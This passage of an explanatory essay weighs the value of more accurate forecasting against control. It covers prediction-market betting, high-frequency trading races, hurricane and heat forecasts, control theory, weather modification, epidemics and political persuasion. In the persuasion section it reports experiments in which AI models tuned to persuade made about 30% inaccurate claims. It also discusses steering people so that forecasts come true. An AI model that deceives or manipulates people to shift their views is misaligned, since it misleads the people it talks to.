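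0.64·ln(1.28) + 0.36·ln(0.72) ≈ 0.04,

or about 4% per bet. When f is 36%, the forecaster bets the same amount against the event and gets the same growth.

After 100 such bets, the stake has typically grown about fiftyfold, though there is about a 9% chance of having lost money. Yet the forecaster's Brier score is only slightly better than the market's, at 0.23 against 0.25, and that difference would look like a plateau on a chart of forecasting skill.

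The growth rate is roughly 2(f − 0.5)², so it is proportional to the square of the distance from the market price. A forecaster who typically differed from the market by 7 points instead of 14 would gain only 1% per bet.

Most people don't bet on forecasts, but Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that gains of this size would help them too. He usually knows already that an event's chance is not 10% or 90%. He consults a market to learn whether it is nearer 55% or 75%, so an improvement of several points is substantial.

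### What limits the winnings

Preseen's founder reported turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which is at least arithmetically possible. If the money grew by 4% with each bet, it would take about 275 successive bets, or about nine a week.

In practice, the bets would soon become too large. A trader with $2 million who followed the Kelly rule would bet $560,000, far more than most of these markets can absorb. Suppose the limit is $5,000 per bet. The trader's bankroll grows exponentially until it reaches about $18,000, which takes roughly 160 bets. After that, each bet earns $1,400 on average however rich the trader is, and reaching $2 million takes about 1,400 more bets. The total works out to a little over 50 bets a week, which an AI could manage.

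Another seven months at the same pace would add about $2.2 million, so the fortune would roughly double rather than grow 57,000-fold again. This fits the founder's statement that the AI could not repeat the feat.

Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices also reduce growth. If they raise the price of a 50-cent contract to 52 cents, growth falls from 4% to 3% per bet. At 55 cents it falls to 1.7%, and a forecaster whose estimates never differed from the market price by more than 5 points would have no reason to bet.

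The calculation also assumes that the forecaster is calibrated. Suppose events the forecaster considers 64% likely actually happen 57% of the time. The forecaster still knows something the market doesn't, but bets too much on it, and their money stops growing.

Shared errors are more dangerous. Suppose the forecaster bets on three contracts at once, putting 28% of the stake on each, and all three depend on the same polls. If the contracts win or lose together, the stake shrinks by about 24% per round. Three unrelated bets, placed one after another, would increase it by 13%. According to an account published by South Park Commons, Preseen tries to limit a related problem, errors shared by its AI agents, by having each agent work independently, using primary records, before combining their estimates.

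Rivals may also know more than the forecaster. If the other side already knows the outcome in one trade out of five, the forecaster loses all of those and wins 64% of the rest. That is 51% of all trades, which leaves almost no edge. For this reason, a FutureSearch tool that scans Kalshi for mispriced markets skips sports, cryptocurrency and markets where insiders may be trading.

A large profit is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Someone who bets at fair prices with no edge has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever multiplying the stake 57,000-fold. If a million such people each started with $35, up to 17 of them could be expected to reach $2 million by luck. The Currency's *Why almost everyone loses except a few sharks on prediction markets* describes a former cook who turned about $2,000 into $41,000 by betting on snowfall and sports, partly with a strategy he developed with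 AI. Up to one in twenty people with no edge could make the same roughly 20-fold gain by luck.

Many profitable trading programs don't forecast better than the market. In an interview in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, says most AIs making money on Polymarket quote prices to other traders, exploit price differences or react first to news. He also describes a hedge fund that tried to judge within 300 seconds whether breaking news would make Bitcoin's price more volatile, a task that required forecasting only five minutes ahead.

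### Races won by microseconds

Traders can profit from very small edges if they use them often enough. Robert Mercer, who used to help run the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, said the firm was right 50.75% of the time. At even odds, that edge gives a growth rate of about 0.01% per bet, so doubling the money takes about 6,200 bets. That would take 17 years at one bet a day, but less than a week at 1,000 independent bets a day.

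*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021), the source of Mercer's figure, measured what traders win with an even smaller advantage. When a price changes in one market, related prices elsewhere are briefly out of date, and the fastest firm can trade at the old price before anyone withdraws it. All the firms see the same public news, so they compete mainly on speed.

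Earlier researchers could not observe these races directly, because ordinary market data omit the orders that fail. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in all. They looked for moments when several traders tried to take or cancel the same offer and only some succeeded.

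Aquilina and colleagues found 537 races a day in the shares of a typical company among the largest 100, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume in those shares. Six firms won 82% of them. The researchers estimated that races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

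In a contest like this, the prize depends on relative advantage. A firm that reacts in 100 microseconds beats one that takes 105. If both become twice as fast, the same firm still wins the same £2, and both have paid for better equipment. The firms' spending on satellite links and rooftop antennas does little for anyone else. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17%. An exchange could end the races by collecting orders for a brief interval and processing them together, so that a lead of a few microseconds no longer mattered.

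Even when two firms in such a contest are both close to the limit of skill, the slightly better one can take most of the prize, but only if luck plays little part. In the London races, random delays inside the exchange let the later message win only about 4% of the time. Chance plays a much larger part in a war or an election, so a slight advantage in forecasting would raise the odds of winning only slightly.

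### Hurricanes and hot days

The benefit of weather forecasts, by contrast, depends on absolute accuracy, because one town's accurate storm warning does not put the next town at a disadvantage. Economists have measured this benefit at lead times of one to three days.

Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied all 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States from 2005 to 2022. They reconstructed the official wind forecasts for each county and compared the errors with the damage and recovery costs, adjusting for the actual wind and rain. Underestimating the wind by 10 metres per second, which can place a storm up to two categories too low, added about $220 million to a county's damage and $20 million to federal recovery spending.

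People evidently act on the forecasts. Counties that expected hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protective measures than counties that expected weaker winds. Molina and Rudik estimate that improvements in wind forecasts since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm. The federal program behind much of the improvement spent about $250 million from 2009 to 2019.

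The dollar figure is less certain than the percentage. The 2024 version by Molina and Rudik also found a 19% saving but put it at $5 billion per storm. According to NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts*, that version covered only 18 especially strong or costly storms, which helps explain the higher average. The US weather agency NOAA helped fund the study, which values NOAA's forecasts. In surveys, households in vulnerable areas were willing to pay a total of about $300 million a year for recent improvements, while the damage data imply savings of about $3.4 billion a year, based on $2 billion per storm and 1.7 storms a year.

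The hurricane estimates imply diminishing returns as errors shrink, because the cost rises with the square of the error. Molina and Rudik's central estimate is that each unit of squared error in forecast wind speed, measured in metres per second, costs a county about $5.5 million. Cutting the error from 4 metres per second to 2 therefore lowers the cost from $88 million to $22 million, a saving of $66 million, while cutting it from 2 to 1 saves only $16.5 million.

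Temperature forecasts show a similar pattern for deaths. In *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms*, Shrader, Thies and colleagues (2026) compared US deaths from 2004 to 2022 with the previous day's temperature forecasts. They tested whether more people died at a given temperature when the forecast was wrong than when it was right. On hot days, forecasts that were too cool increased deaths, while forecasts that were too warm made no significant difference.

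This asymmetry gives accuracy its value. Suppose a hot day causes 10 deaths when the forecast is right, 14 when it is too cool and 10 when it is too warm. If the two errors are equally common, inaccurate forecasts lead to an average of 12 deaths, so perfect forecasts would save an average of two lives on each hot day that would otherwise have been forecast wrongly. If a forecast that was too warm instead made people so careful that only 6 died, the average would be 10 and accuracy would save no lives on average.

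Shrader and colleagues then asked professional forecasters how much further three-day-ahead temperature forecasts could improve by 2100. The median answer was that errors would fall by about half. The same proportional fall in day-ahead errors would save around 2,000 American lives a year in today's climate. Much faster progress would save around 2,900, close to the total for perfect forecasts. The early improvements bring most of the benefit because halving an error removes three quarters of its square.

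In Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026), Shrader says the results contradict the idea that better forecasts have already delivered most of their benefits. That is right about present forecasts, but the results also imply that even a superhuman intelligence could save at most roughly 3,000 lives a year through better day-ahead temperature forecasts alone. That limit would be higher in a hotter climate, or if people found better ways to act on the forecasts.

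People also give things up when they act on a forecast, such as working hours. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023), an earlier study with overlapping authors, used US deaths from 2005 to 2017 and found that halving the forecast error would save 2,200 lives a year. Allowing for what people give up, it valued the improvement at $2.1 billion a year, about a tenth of the usual monetary value of the lives saved. The total over the rest of the century was $112 billion.

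### When a better forecast changes nothing

On mild days, errors in temperature forecasts had no significant effect on deaths. Someone who expects 18 degrees and gets 21 may dress too warmly but is in no danger. Similarly, the measured value of better hurricane forecasts came entirely from counties that had hurricane-force winds.

Greater accuracy can also add no value when the forecast is about something dangerous. A hypothetical town can spend $1 million on barriers whenever a storm approaches. Without them, a flood would cost $10 million, so the town should put them up whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. Floods follow 30% of storms. The table lists forecasters from least to most accurate, each of whom sorts the storms into two groups by flood risk. The groups are the same size except in the last row, where 30% of storms get a forecast of 100%.

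| Forecasts | Brier score | Storms for which the town puts up barriers | Average cost per storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every storm | 0.21 | All | $1 million |
| 20% or 40% | 0.20 | All | $1 million |
| 5% or 55% | 0.15 | Half | $750,000 |
| 0% or 60% | 0.12 | Half | $500,000 |
| 0% or 100% | 0 | 30% | $300,000 |

The improvement from the first row to the second is worth nothing, because both 20% and 40% are above the town's threshold. The next two improvements are worth $250,000 each. Perfect forecasts then save only another $200,000, although this is by far the largest improvement in the Brier score. The benefit curve starts flat, becomes steep and flattens again, so the skill curve alone would not show which improvements save the most money.

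This problem affects traders less, because they can adjust the size of a bet to every small change in the forecast. A forecast used by thousands of towns with different costs is an intermediate case, since a small improvement would usually lead a few of them to change their plans.

People may also ignore a forecast that ought to affect their plans. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that his political movement was spending heavily to bring about a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by monitoring data centers. He asked two AI forecasters how likely the treaty was, and one gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. The forecasts seem to have changed nothing, and he stayed hopeful, reasoning that the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters have proved themselves. He may be right, and a project with a 1% chance can be worthwhile if success matters enough.

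### The same accuracy for less money

AI can also make forecasts more useful by making them cheaper, even without making them more accurate. Alexander's forecast about colds cost $8, and Schwarz, whose company sells AI forecasts, says one typically costs a dollar or two to run.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 small decisions a year, such as how much of each product to order, and a good forecast would improve each by $20 on average. If a human team charged $20,000 per forecast, the company would never buy one. If an AI made equally good forecasts for $2 each, the company would buy all 10,000 and gain $180,000 a year.

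Low cost matters most for questions that no one would have paid people to answer. It also makes short-range forecasts more useful by letting an AI revise them every hour as news arrives. A human team that needs two weeks can't help with a decision due tomorrow. If AI systems have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, as the Forecasting Research Institute thinks likely, these gains are available now and don't depend on how much further accuracy can rise.

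The benefits of more accurate forecasts depend on people knowing what to ask. When Schwarz showed an early and much less accurate forecaster to dozens of consumers and managers, he was surprised that they struggled to think of anything to forecast, even though their daily decisions relied on guesses about the future. Many had never defined the outcome they wanted in measurable terms.

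## Whether control can replace prediction

If an object's distance from a target doubles every second, someone who measures its starting position to 20 binary digits, or about one part in a million, can predict its path for about 20 seconds. By then the error is as large as the whole range of possible positions. Predicting its path for 40 seconds would take 40 digits, or about one part in a trillion. But someone who can check the object every second and push it back can keep it near the target indefinitely, using slightly more than one binary digit of information per second.

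Over 1,000 seconds, the controller uses at least 1,000 digits, about as many as the forecaster would need to predict that far. Control therefore requires no less information in total, but the controller can gather it gradually. No instrument could measure all 1,000 digits at the start, because most of them describe distances far smaller than an atom. The controller measures each digit later, after the doubling has made it large enough to detect.

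### How much information and force control takes

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to stabilize a system of this kind. If a deviation grows by a factor of a at each step, the controller must receive more than log₂(a) bits per step, so more than one bit when a is 2. In *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009) credit Tatikonda and Mitter with an influential treatment of systems whose random disturbances have a maximum size, and Nair and Evans with the case where disturbances can be arbitrarily large.

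Suppose random shoves also move the object by up to 10 centimetres every second. The controller knows that the object is within a distance C of the target, and each second a sensor reports only whether it is in the left, middle or right third of that range. The controller then knows the position to within C/3 and pushes accordingly. The remaining error doubles to 2C/3, and a shove adds up to 10 centimetres. The range settles where C = 2C/3 + 10, which gives 30 centimetres. With M possible reports instead of three, it settles at

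C = 10/(1 − 2/M).

| Possible reports per second | Bits per second | Largest distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | no limit |
| 3 | 1.6 | 30 cm |
| 4 | 2 | 20 cm |
| 8 | 3 | 13 cm |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10.02 cm |

Better measurement soon stops helping, because no measurement can reveal the next shove in advance. Delay is far more harmful than imprecise measurement. With perfect measurements that arrive one second late, the largest distance is 30 centimetres, and it rises to 70 centimetres at two seconds and 6.3 metres at five. This supports Branwen's point that speed can substitute for good prediction, and shows how quickly a slow controller loses the benefit of a good sensor.

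Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that the smallest workable number of different reports is the whole-number part of a, plus one, where a is the factor by which the deviation grows at each step. A system whose deviation exactly doubles needs three possible reports. If the deviation grows more slowly, two are enough, so each report can be a single yes or no. If reports can vary in length, an average of just over one bit per step is enough for doubling too.

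The theorem depends on assumptions about how large the shoves can be and how many reports are lost. A fixed set of reports works only if the shoves have a maximum size, because otherwise a rare, very large shove eventually throws the object far outside the sensor's range. Nair and Evans showed that without a maximum size, the controller must be able to search wider and wider ranges until it finds the object again, and very large shoves must be rare enough for this to work. In the doubling example, each lost report multiplies the squared error by four, so if more than a quarter of reports are lost at random, the average squared error grows without limit, however detailed the others are.

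The basic theorem also assumes the controller can push arbitrarily hard. Suppose instead that its strongest push moves the object 40 centimetres. Once the object is more than 50 centimetres away, it moves further out every second even if every random shove helps. If the shoves can be arbitrarily large, the object will eventually cross that line. *Instabilizability Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems Under Control Input Constraints* (Cetinkaya and Kishida, 2021) reviews earlier proofs of this kind and extends them to controllers with a limited average force. If that average is below a certain level, the average squared deviation grows without limit under any strategy, so a more intelligent controller would fail too.

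Finally, the controller must be able to observe and influence every unstable part of the system. This is easy for one object on a track, but it is often the hardest condition to meet in the atmosphere or an economy. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) adds that holding a system at a point and keeping it within a region are fundamentally different problems in nonlinear systems, which include nearly all realistic ones.

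### Controlling chaos with small pushes

A chaotic system can sometimes be controlled with very little force. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) builds on the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating paths (periodic orbits). These are all unstable, so the system never stays on one for long. But keeping it on a path it could already follow takes much less force than making it do something new.

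Their method begins by measuring the uncontrolled system once per cycle. The controller doesn't need the equations of motion. Near-repeats in the measurements reveal some of the system's periodic orbits, and the controller picks the most useful one. In a chemical reactor, for example, this might be the orbit with the highest average output.

The controller then estimates two numbers from the data. One is the factor λ by which a small deviation from the orbit grows in each cycle. The other is the distance g that the orbit shifts when the controller changes some setting, such as a valve, by one unit. If the system is a distance d from the orbit and the controller changes the setting by p, the deviation after the next cycle is

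λd − (λ − 1)gp.

Setting this to zero gives p = λd/((λ − 1)g). If λ is 2 and g is 1, the controller must change the setting by twice the deviation. In systems with more dimensions, deviations grow in some directions and shrink on their own in others, so the controller cancels only the growing part.

If the largest allowed change is 0.02, the method works only within 0.01 of the orbit. The controller therefore does nothing until the system comes that close on its own, then makes a small correction every cycle. Weaker controls mean a longer wait. In Ott and colleagues' numerical example, making the controls ten times weaker makes the average wait about 15 times longer. Small bounded noise does not disrupt the control, but an occasional large disturbance knocks the system off the orbit, and the wait begins again.

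Researchers have used the method on lasers, chemical reactions and heart tissue, according to Ott (2006). A related technique, called targeting, uses small pushes to bring a chaotic system to a chosen state. In 1985, NASA made the first spacecraft encounter with a comet by redirecting an old probe that had little fuel left. The probe's path around the Earth and Moon was chaotic, so small burns could change it greatly. The redirection worked because NASA could calculate the effect of each burn very accurately, so control depended on good prediction.

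The original method is much less promising for controlling the weather. A laser may return close to a chosen state thousands of times a second, but the atmosphere has so many variables that it almost never comes close to repeating an earlier state. Weather control would need pushes that work from whatever state the atmosphere is in.

### Steering simulated weather

*Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) tested this on a three-variable model of chaos. The model's path loops around one of two "wings" and switches between them at irregular times, and the goal was to keep it in one wing. One run of the model stood in for nature, and the controller received only noisy measurements of it every eight steps.

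After each measurement, the controller made three forecasts from slightly different starting states. If any of them switched wings, the controller nudged nature at each of the next seven steps. It based the direction of the nudge on the difference between a forecast that switched and one that did not. Random nudges didn't work. The table shows how often the controller succeeded when it forecast four loops ahead, in 40 trials of 8,000 steps (about 107 loops) each.

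| Size of each nudge | As a share of typical measurement error | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.4% | 5% |
| 0.03 | 2.1% | 97.5% |
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 52.5% |

Forecasting four loops ahead was therefore enough to control the system for more than 100 loops. But control still depended on forecasting. Success rates were very low when the controller forecast less than about 2.5 loops ahead, which is close to the average time the path takes to switch.

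The small nudges probably worked because they added up. A single push much smaller than the uncertainty about the current state should barely change the odds. By combining many measurements, the controller estimated the state to within about 0.32. Seven nudges of 0.05 total 0.35, which is about the same size as that uncertainty, while seven nudges of 0.02 total only 0.14. Larger nudges sometimes made matters worse.

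In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) then used small nudges to prevent extreme events in a somewhat larger toy model that the controller could only partly observe.

In earlier work, Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues simulated two hurricanes from 1992, Iniki and Andrew (*Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*). Forecasters normally use software to search for the smallest change to a model's starting state that makes it fit the observations. Hoffman and colleagues used the same software to search for the smallest change that would reduce damage a few hours later. A previous experiment had used it to move the simulated Iniki to a different position within six hours.

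Under their damage formula, even partial control would be valuable. Damage begins at winds of 25 metres per second and rises smoothly until it becomes total at 90. Reducing the wind from 50 to 40 metres per second cuts the damage from 32% of property value to 13%.

The experiments succeeded in the simulation, but the changes required a very large amount of energy. *A 4D-Var study* from 2005, which weakened a simulated Hurricane Andrew, also reported a large energy requirement. Hoffman and colleagues also treated the model as reality, so they knew exactly what the storm would do without intervention and what each change would achieve.

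*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) dropped the assumption of perfect foresight. Every hour for three days, the controller ran 100 one-hour forecasts of a simulated tropical cyclone, then chose where to remove water vapor from the air just above the sea. The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, all except the one that allowed changes in the fewest places.

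Interventions worked best about 250 kilometres from the storm's center. By moving the intervention every hour, the controller could keep the treated area below 1,000 square kilometres at a time, compared with roughly 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the ocean. This is good evidence that frequent feedback can greatly reduce the scale of an intervention. However, each version covered only one simulated storm, and Sawada and colleagues leave estimating the overall success rate to later work.

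Researchers have continued to improve the search for small pushes. In 2026, Kuroki, Hashimoto and colleagues combined two control methods to find localized changes, but said that influencing extreme weather was still far from operational practice. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses AI weather models to search for ways to reduce rainfall. These models run much faster than physics-based ones, which allows many more trials, but they may be poor places to test small pushes. Several groups have found that small errors don't grow as quickly in AI models as in physics-based ones, so a push could behave differently in the real atmosphere.

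### What separates simulations from a real storm

The controller in the cyclone experiment received hourly wind, temperature and humidity readings at points 10 kilometres apart throughout the storm region, with a typical wind error of only 0.1 metres per second. No existing network observes the inside of a hurricane in that detail.

The interventions required are also very large. Sawada and colleagues reduced water vapor by about half a gram per kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that is roughly 300,000 tonnes of water. They suggest that a chemical film on the sea might reduce evaporation enough, but no one knows how well it would work in a storm or how it would affect marine life. Hoffman and colleagues considered heating the air with microwaves from a solar power station in space. At the intensity they assumed, one six-gigawatt station could heat an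 area two kilometres square, so heating an area 100 kilometres square would take 2,500.

Real attempts to weaken hurricanes have had little success. In September 1961, an aircraft released eight canisters of silver iodide into Hurricane Esther. The experiment led to Project Stormfury, which lasted from 1962 to 1981 and never established that seeding worked. Hurricanes strengthen and weaken on their own, which makes it hard to tell what an intervention has done.

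Better forecasts would shorten the trials needed to test whether seeding weakens storms. Suppose seeding reduces a storm's peak wind by 10%, while forecasts of that wind are typically off by 20%. A standard trial would need about 126 storms, half of them unseeded, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the forecast error fell to 10%, about 32 storms would be enough. With two suitable storms a year, the trial would take 16 years instead of 63.

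Side effects create legal problems even when no one can prove who caused them. In October 1947, American researchers dropped dry ice into a hurricane moving out to sea. The storm then turned and struck the coast near Savannah, Georgia. Later analysis suggested that the turn had begun before the seeding, but many people blamed the researchers. A government that steered a storm away from one city and towards another would face much stronger claims. A 1977 treaty bans hostile uses of weather modification, but it doesn't settle who should pay when a peaceful attempt goes wrong. Miyoshi and Sun say any real operation would need social, ethical and legal agreement first.

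A team led by Huang hopes eventually to try steering a storm entirely over the open ocean, Gizmodo reports. The hurricane scientist Kerry Emanuel doubts that cloud seeding is the best way to produce the necessary pushes, because it works only in certain conditions. At present, evacuation and stronger buildings are much more practical ways to reduce hurricane damage. A more intelligent planner might find a better method, but it would still have to test that method on real storms.

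### Keeping an outbreak from growing

Health authorities already control some epidemics without long-range forecasts. They try to keep the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1, so that each round of infections is smaller than the last.

Suppose each person with a new disease would infect three others if no one took precautions. Vaccinating half the population with a vaccine that prevents 80% of infections reduces this number to 3 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.8. If testing also finds 70% of infected people, and isolation prevents three quarters of the infections they would have caused, the number falls to 1.8 × (1 − 0.525) = 0.86. After ten rounds of transmission, 1,000 new infections per round would fall to about 210. To choose these measures, officials need to know roughly how fast the disease is spreading now and how well each measure works, but they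 don't need to predict when infections will peak.

Delaying isolation can undo this. The next table assumes that people are equally infectious on each of eight days and that everything else stays the same. Isolation after two days then prevents three quarters of a person's infections, as in the example above.

| Days infectious before isolation | Reproduction number | New infections after ten rounds, starting from 1,000 |
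|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 210 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 1,130 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 4,800 |

One extra day determines whether an outbreak shrinks or slowly grows. More detailed models give a similar result. *Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19* (Kretzschmar et al., 2020) started with a reproduction number of 1.2 under social distancing. Tracing and isolating contacts without delay reduced it to 0.8. If people waited three days or more for a test after developing symptoms, even perfect tracing could not bring it below 1.

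The SARS outbreak of 2003 was easier to control than COVID-19 because people with SARS were most infectious well after their symptoms began. Health authorities ended the outbreak within months, after about 8,100 recorded cases, by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. They had no vaccine. People with COVID-19 often spread the virus before they felt ill, so the same measures came too late to prevent many infections.

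Delays also determine how far ahead officials must look. Suppose hospital admissions grow by 10% a day, the data are ten days old, and new restrictions take another 14 days to affect admissions. By the time the restrictions work, admissions will be about 10 times the reported level. To stay within capacity, officials must act by the time reported admissions reach about 10% of capacity. They are in effect relying on a 24-day forecast, even though forecasts of new cases have failed within a week during surges. They can allow for forecast errors by acting early, but they will then sometimes close schools for a wave that would have faded anyway.

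Greater intelligence could help by designing a better vaccine or a faster test, both of which make control easier without improving any forecast. It would help less where people refuse vaccines or can't afford to stay at home. The virus can also evolve a variant that infects vaccinated people and pushes the reproduction number back above 1, so the controller has to detect the variant and respond before it spreads widely.

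### How far AI can move political opinions

Persuasion is one of the main means of control in politics, and conventional persuasion is weak. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising*, by Coppock and colleagues (2020), combined 59 experiments on US campaign ads and found that an average ad changed vote choice by less than one percentage point. The effects were small regardless of who made the ad or who watched it.

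Conversations with AI have larger effects in experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, with almost 77,000 participants in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of people who had discussed it with a persuasive AI to those of a control group.

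The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions changed opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who initially disagreed. Conversations with GPT-4o kept 36–42% of their effect about a month later.

Larger models were only moderately more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 points. Special training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than a point. A small open model trained for persuasion could match GPT-4o, so a campaign doesn't need the best model to get much of the benefit.

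The most successful approach was to give people many facts and claims. But the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of changes, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. An honest persuader would presumably be somewhat less persuasive.

Elections seem harder to influence than opinions on single issues. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested AI persuasion on about 2,300 people before the 2024 US election. A model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects on opposition voters were about 10 points in Canada and Poland, where voters may have had less fixed views of the candidates.

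*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than skilled people in written conversations. This is evidence against the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, but it doesn't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

All these experiments recruit people who agree to have the conversation, which seriously limits their use as a guide to elections. Real campaigns have to get voters' attention, and their opponents campaign too. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect of contact on vote choice was zero.

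### The gains from shifting an outcome

The number of people an AI reaches can matter more than its skill. Suppose a forecast gives a candidate 49.5% of the vote, with a typical error of two points, so the candidate has a 40% chance of winning. A persuasive conversation moves each voter by four points, and 40% of that effect lasts until election day. This example assumes, in the AI's favor, that those points are points of vote share.

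If a campaign persuades 5% of voters to have the conversation, it gains 0.08 points, and its chance of winning rises to about 42%. If the owner of a popular chatbot reaches half of all voters, the gain is 0.8 points and the chance rises to 56%. The AI is equally persuasive in both cases, and neither campaign can forecast the election any better than before.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives this kind of influence its name and defines it as the largest average change in people's outcomes that a firm can cause by choosing among the actions open to it. In the example, the campaign's performative power is 0.08 points and the chatbot owner's is 0.8.

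A firm can do well by learning what people are going to do, or by steering them towards something that suits it. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and no one can forecast it any better. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25. If a firm can raise the chance to 95%, its expected score falls to 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, even though it understands the event no better. It also makes the outcome it wants more likely, which a perfect forecast alone would not do.

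A firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering people. If the firm's loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in people's outcomes, and its performative power is P, steering can reduce its average loss by at most L × P. A small shop in a competitive market has almost no power over what its customers want, so it can gain only by predicting them. A dominant search engine can change what people buy by changing the order of its results. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey, discusses using performative power in antitrust investigations.

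A forecast can itself influence what happens. The survey traces this idea to work in the 1950s by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon on public predictions that change what people do. If a trusted forecaster says a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If the forecaster says the bank is safe, customers may leave their money there and the bank survives. Either forecast would be correct, so the forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy alone. As people rely more on AI forecasts, whoever publishes them could gain this influence even if the forecasts become no more accurate.

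Performative power comes largely from position, such as market share or public office. A more intelligent actor might gain more of it by winning customers or allies, but until then it could have very little ability to steer outcomes.

### Opponents, weak levers and unknown effects

An opponent makes control harder. In the example of the object that doubles its distance, a controller with perfect measurements needs a push of at least 20 centimetres to counter random shoves of up to 10. If an opponent can add another 20 centimetres to each shove, the controller needs a push of 60. Two political campaigns with equally good AI may cancel much of each other's effect while both still pay for the AI. Greater intelligence helps most against an opponent who lacks it, just as the trading advantages shrink when competitors catch up.

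Some actions, such as building a factory that takes three years to complete, take effect too slowly for short-range forecasts to guide them. A central bank's interest-rate change can take a year or more to affect inflation, and more frequent meetings would not help, because the delay is in the economy's response. Controlling inflation better would require either a faster tool, such as direct payments to households, or a better forecast of inflation.

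Other mistakes can't be corrected at all. The object that passes the 50-centimetre line is lost. A government that misjudges a rival's response and starts a war may also be unable to undo the damage. To avoid crossing such a line, a controller has to know roughly where it is before reaching it, and feedback gives little help in locating a line that no one has crossed.

Control also requires predicting what each action will do. If the controller of the doubling object is wrong about which way a push will move it, a push meant to cancel the deviation doubles it instead. The object then ends up four times as far away, compared with twice as far if it had not been pushed. With an object on a track, one test push would reveal the mistake. A single test in politics is rarely so clear. A ceasefire may collapse after peacekeepers arrive even if they made it more secure.

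AI forecasters have done worse on conditional questions of this kind than on ordinary ones. An actor can get better answers by running experiments, as the persuasion researchers did when they randomly assigned tens of thousands of people to different conversations. A company can run such tests on its website every day, but a foreign ministry has few opportunities to do so, and the cases it could learn from differ in many ways. Control is therefore most likely to replace long-range prediction where an actor can run many cheap trials, see the results quickly and survive the failures.
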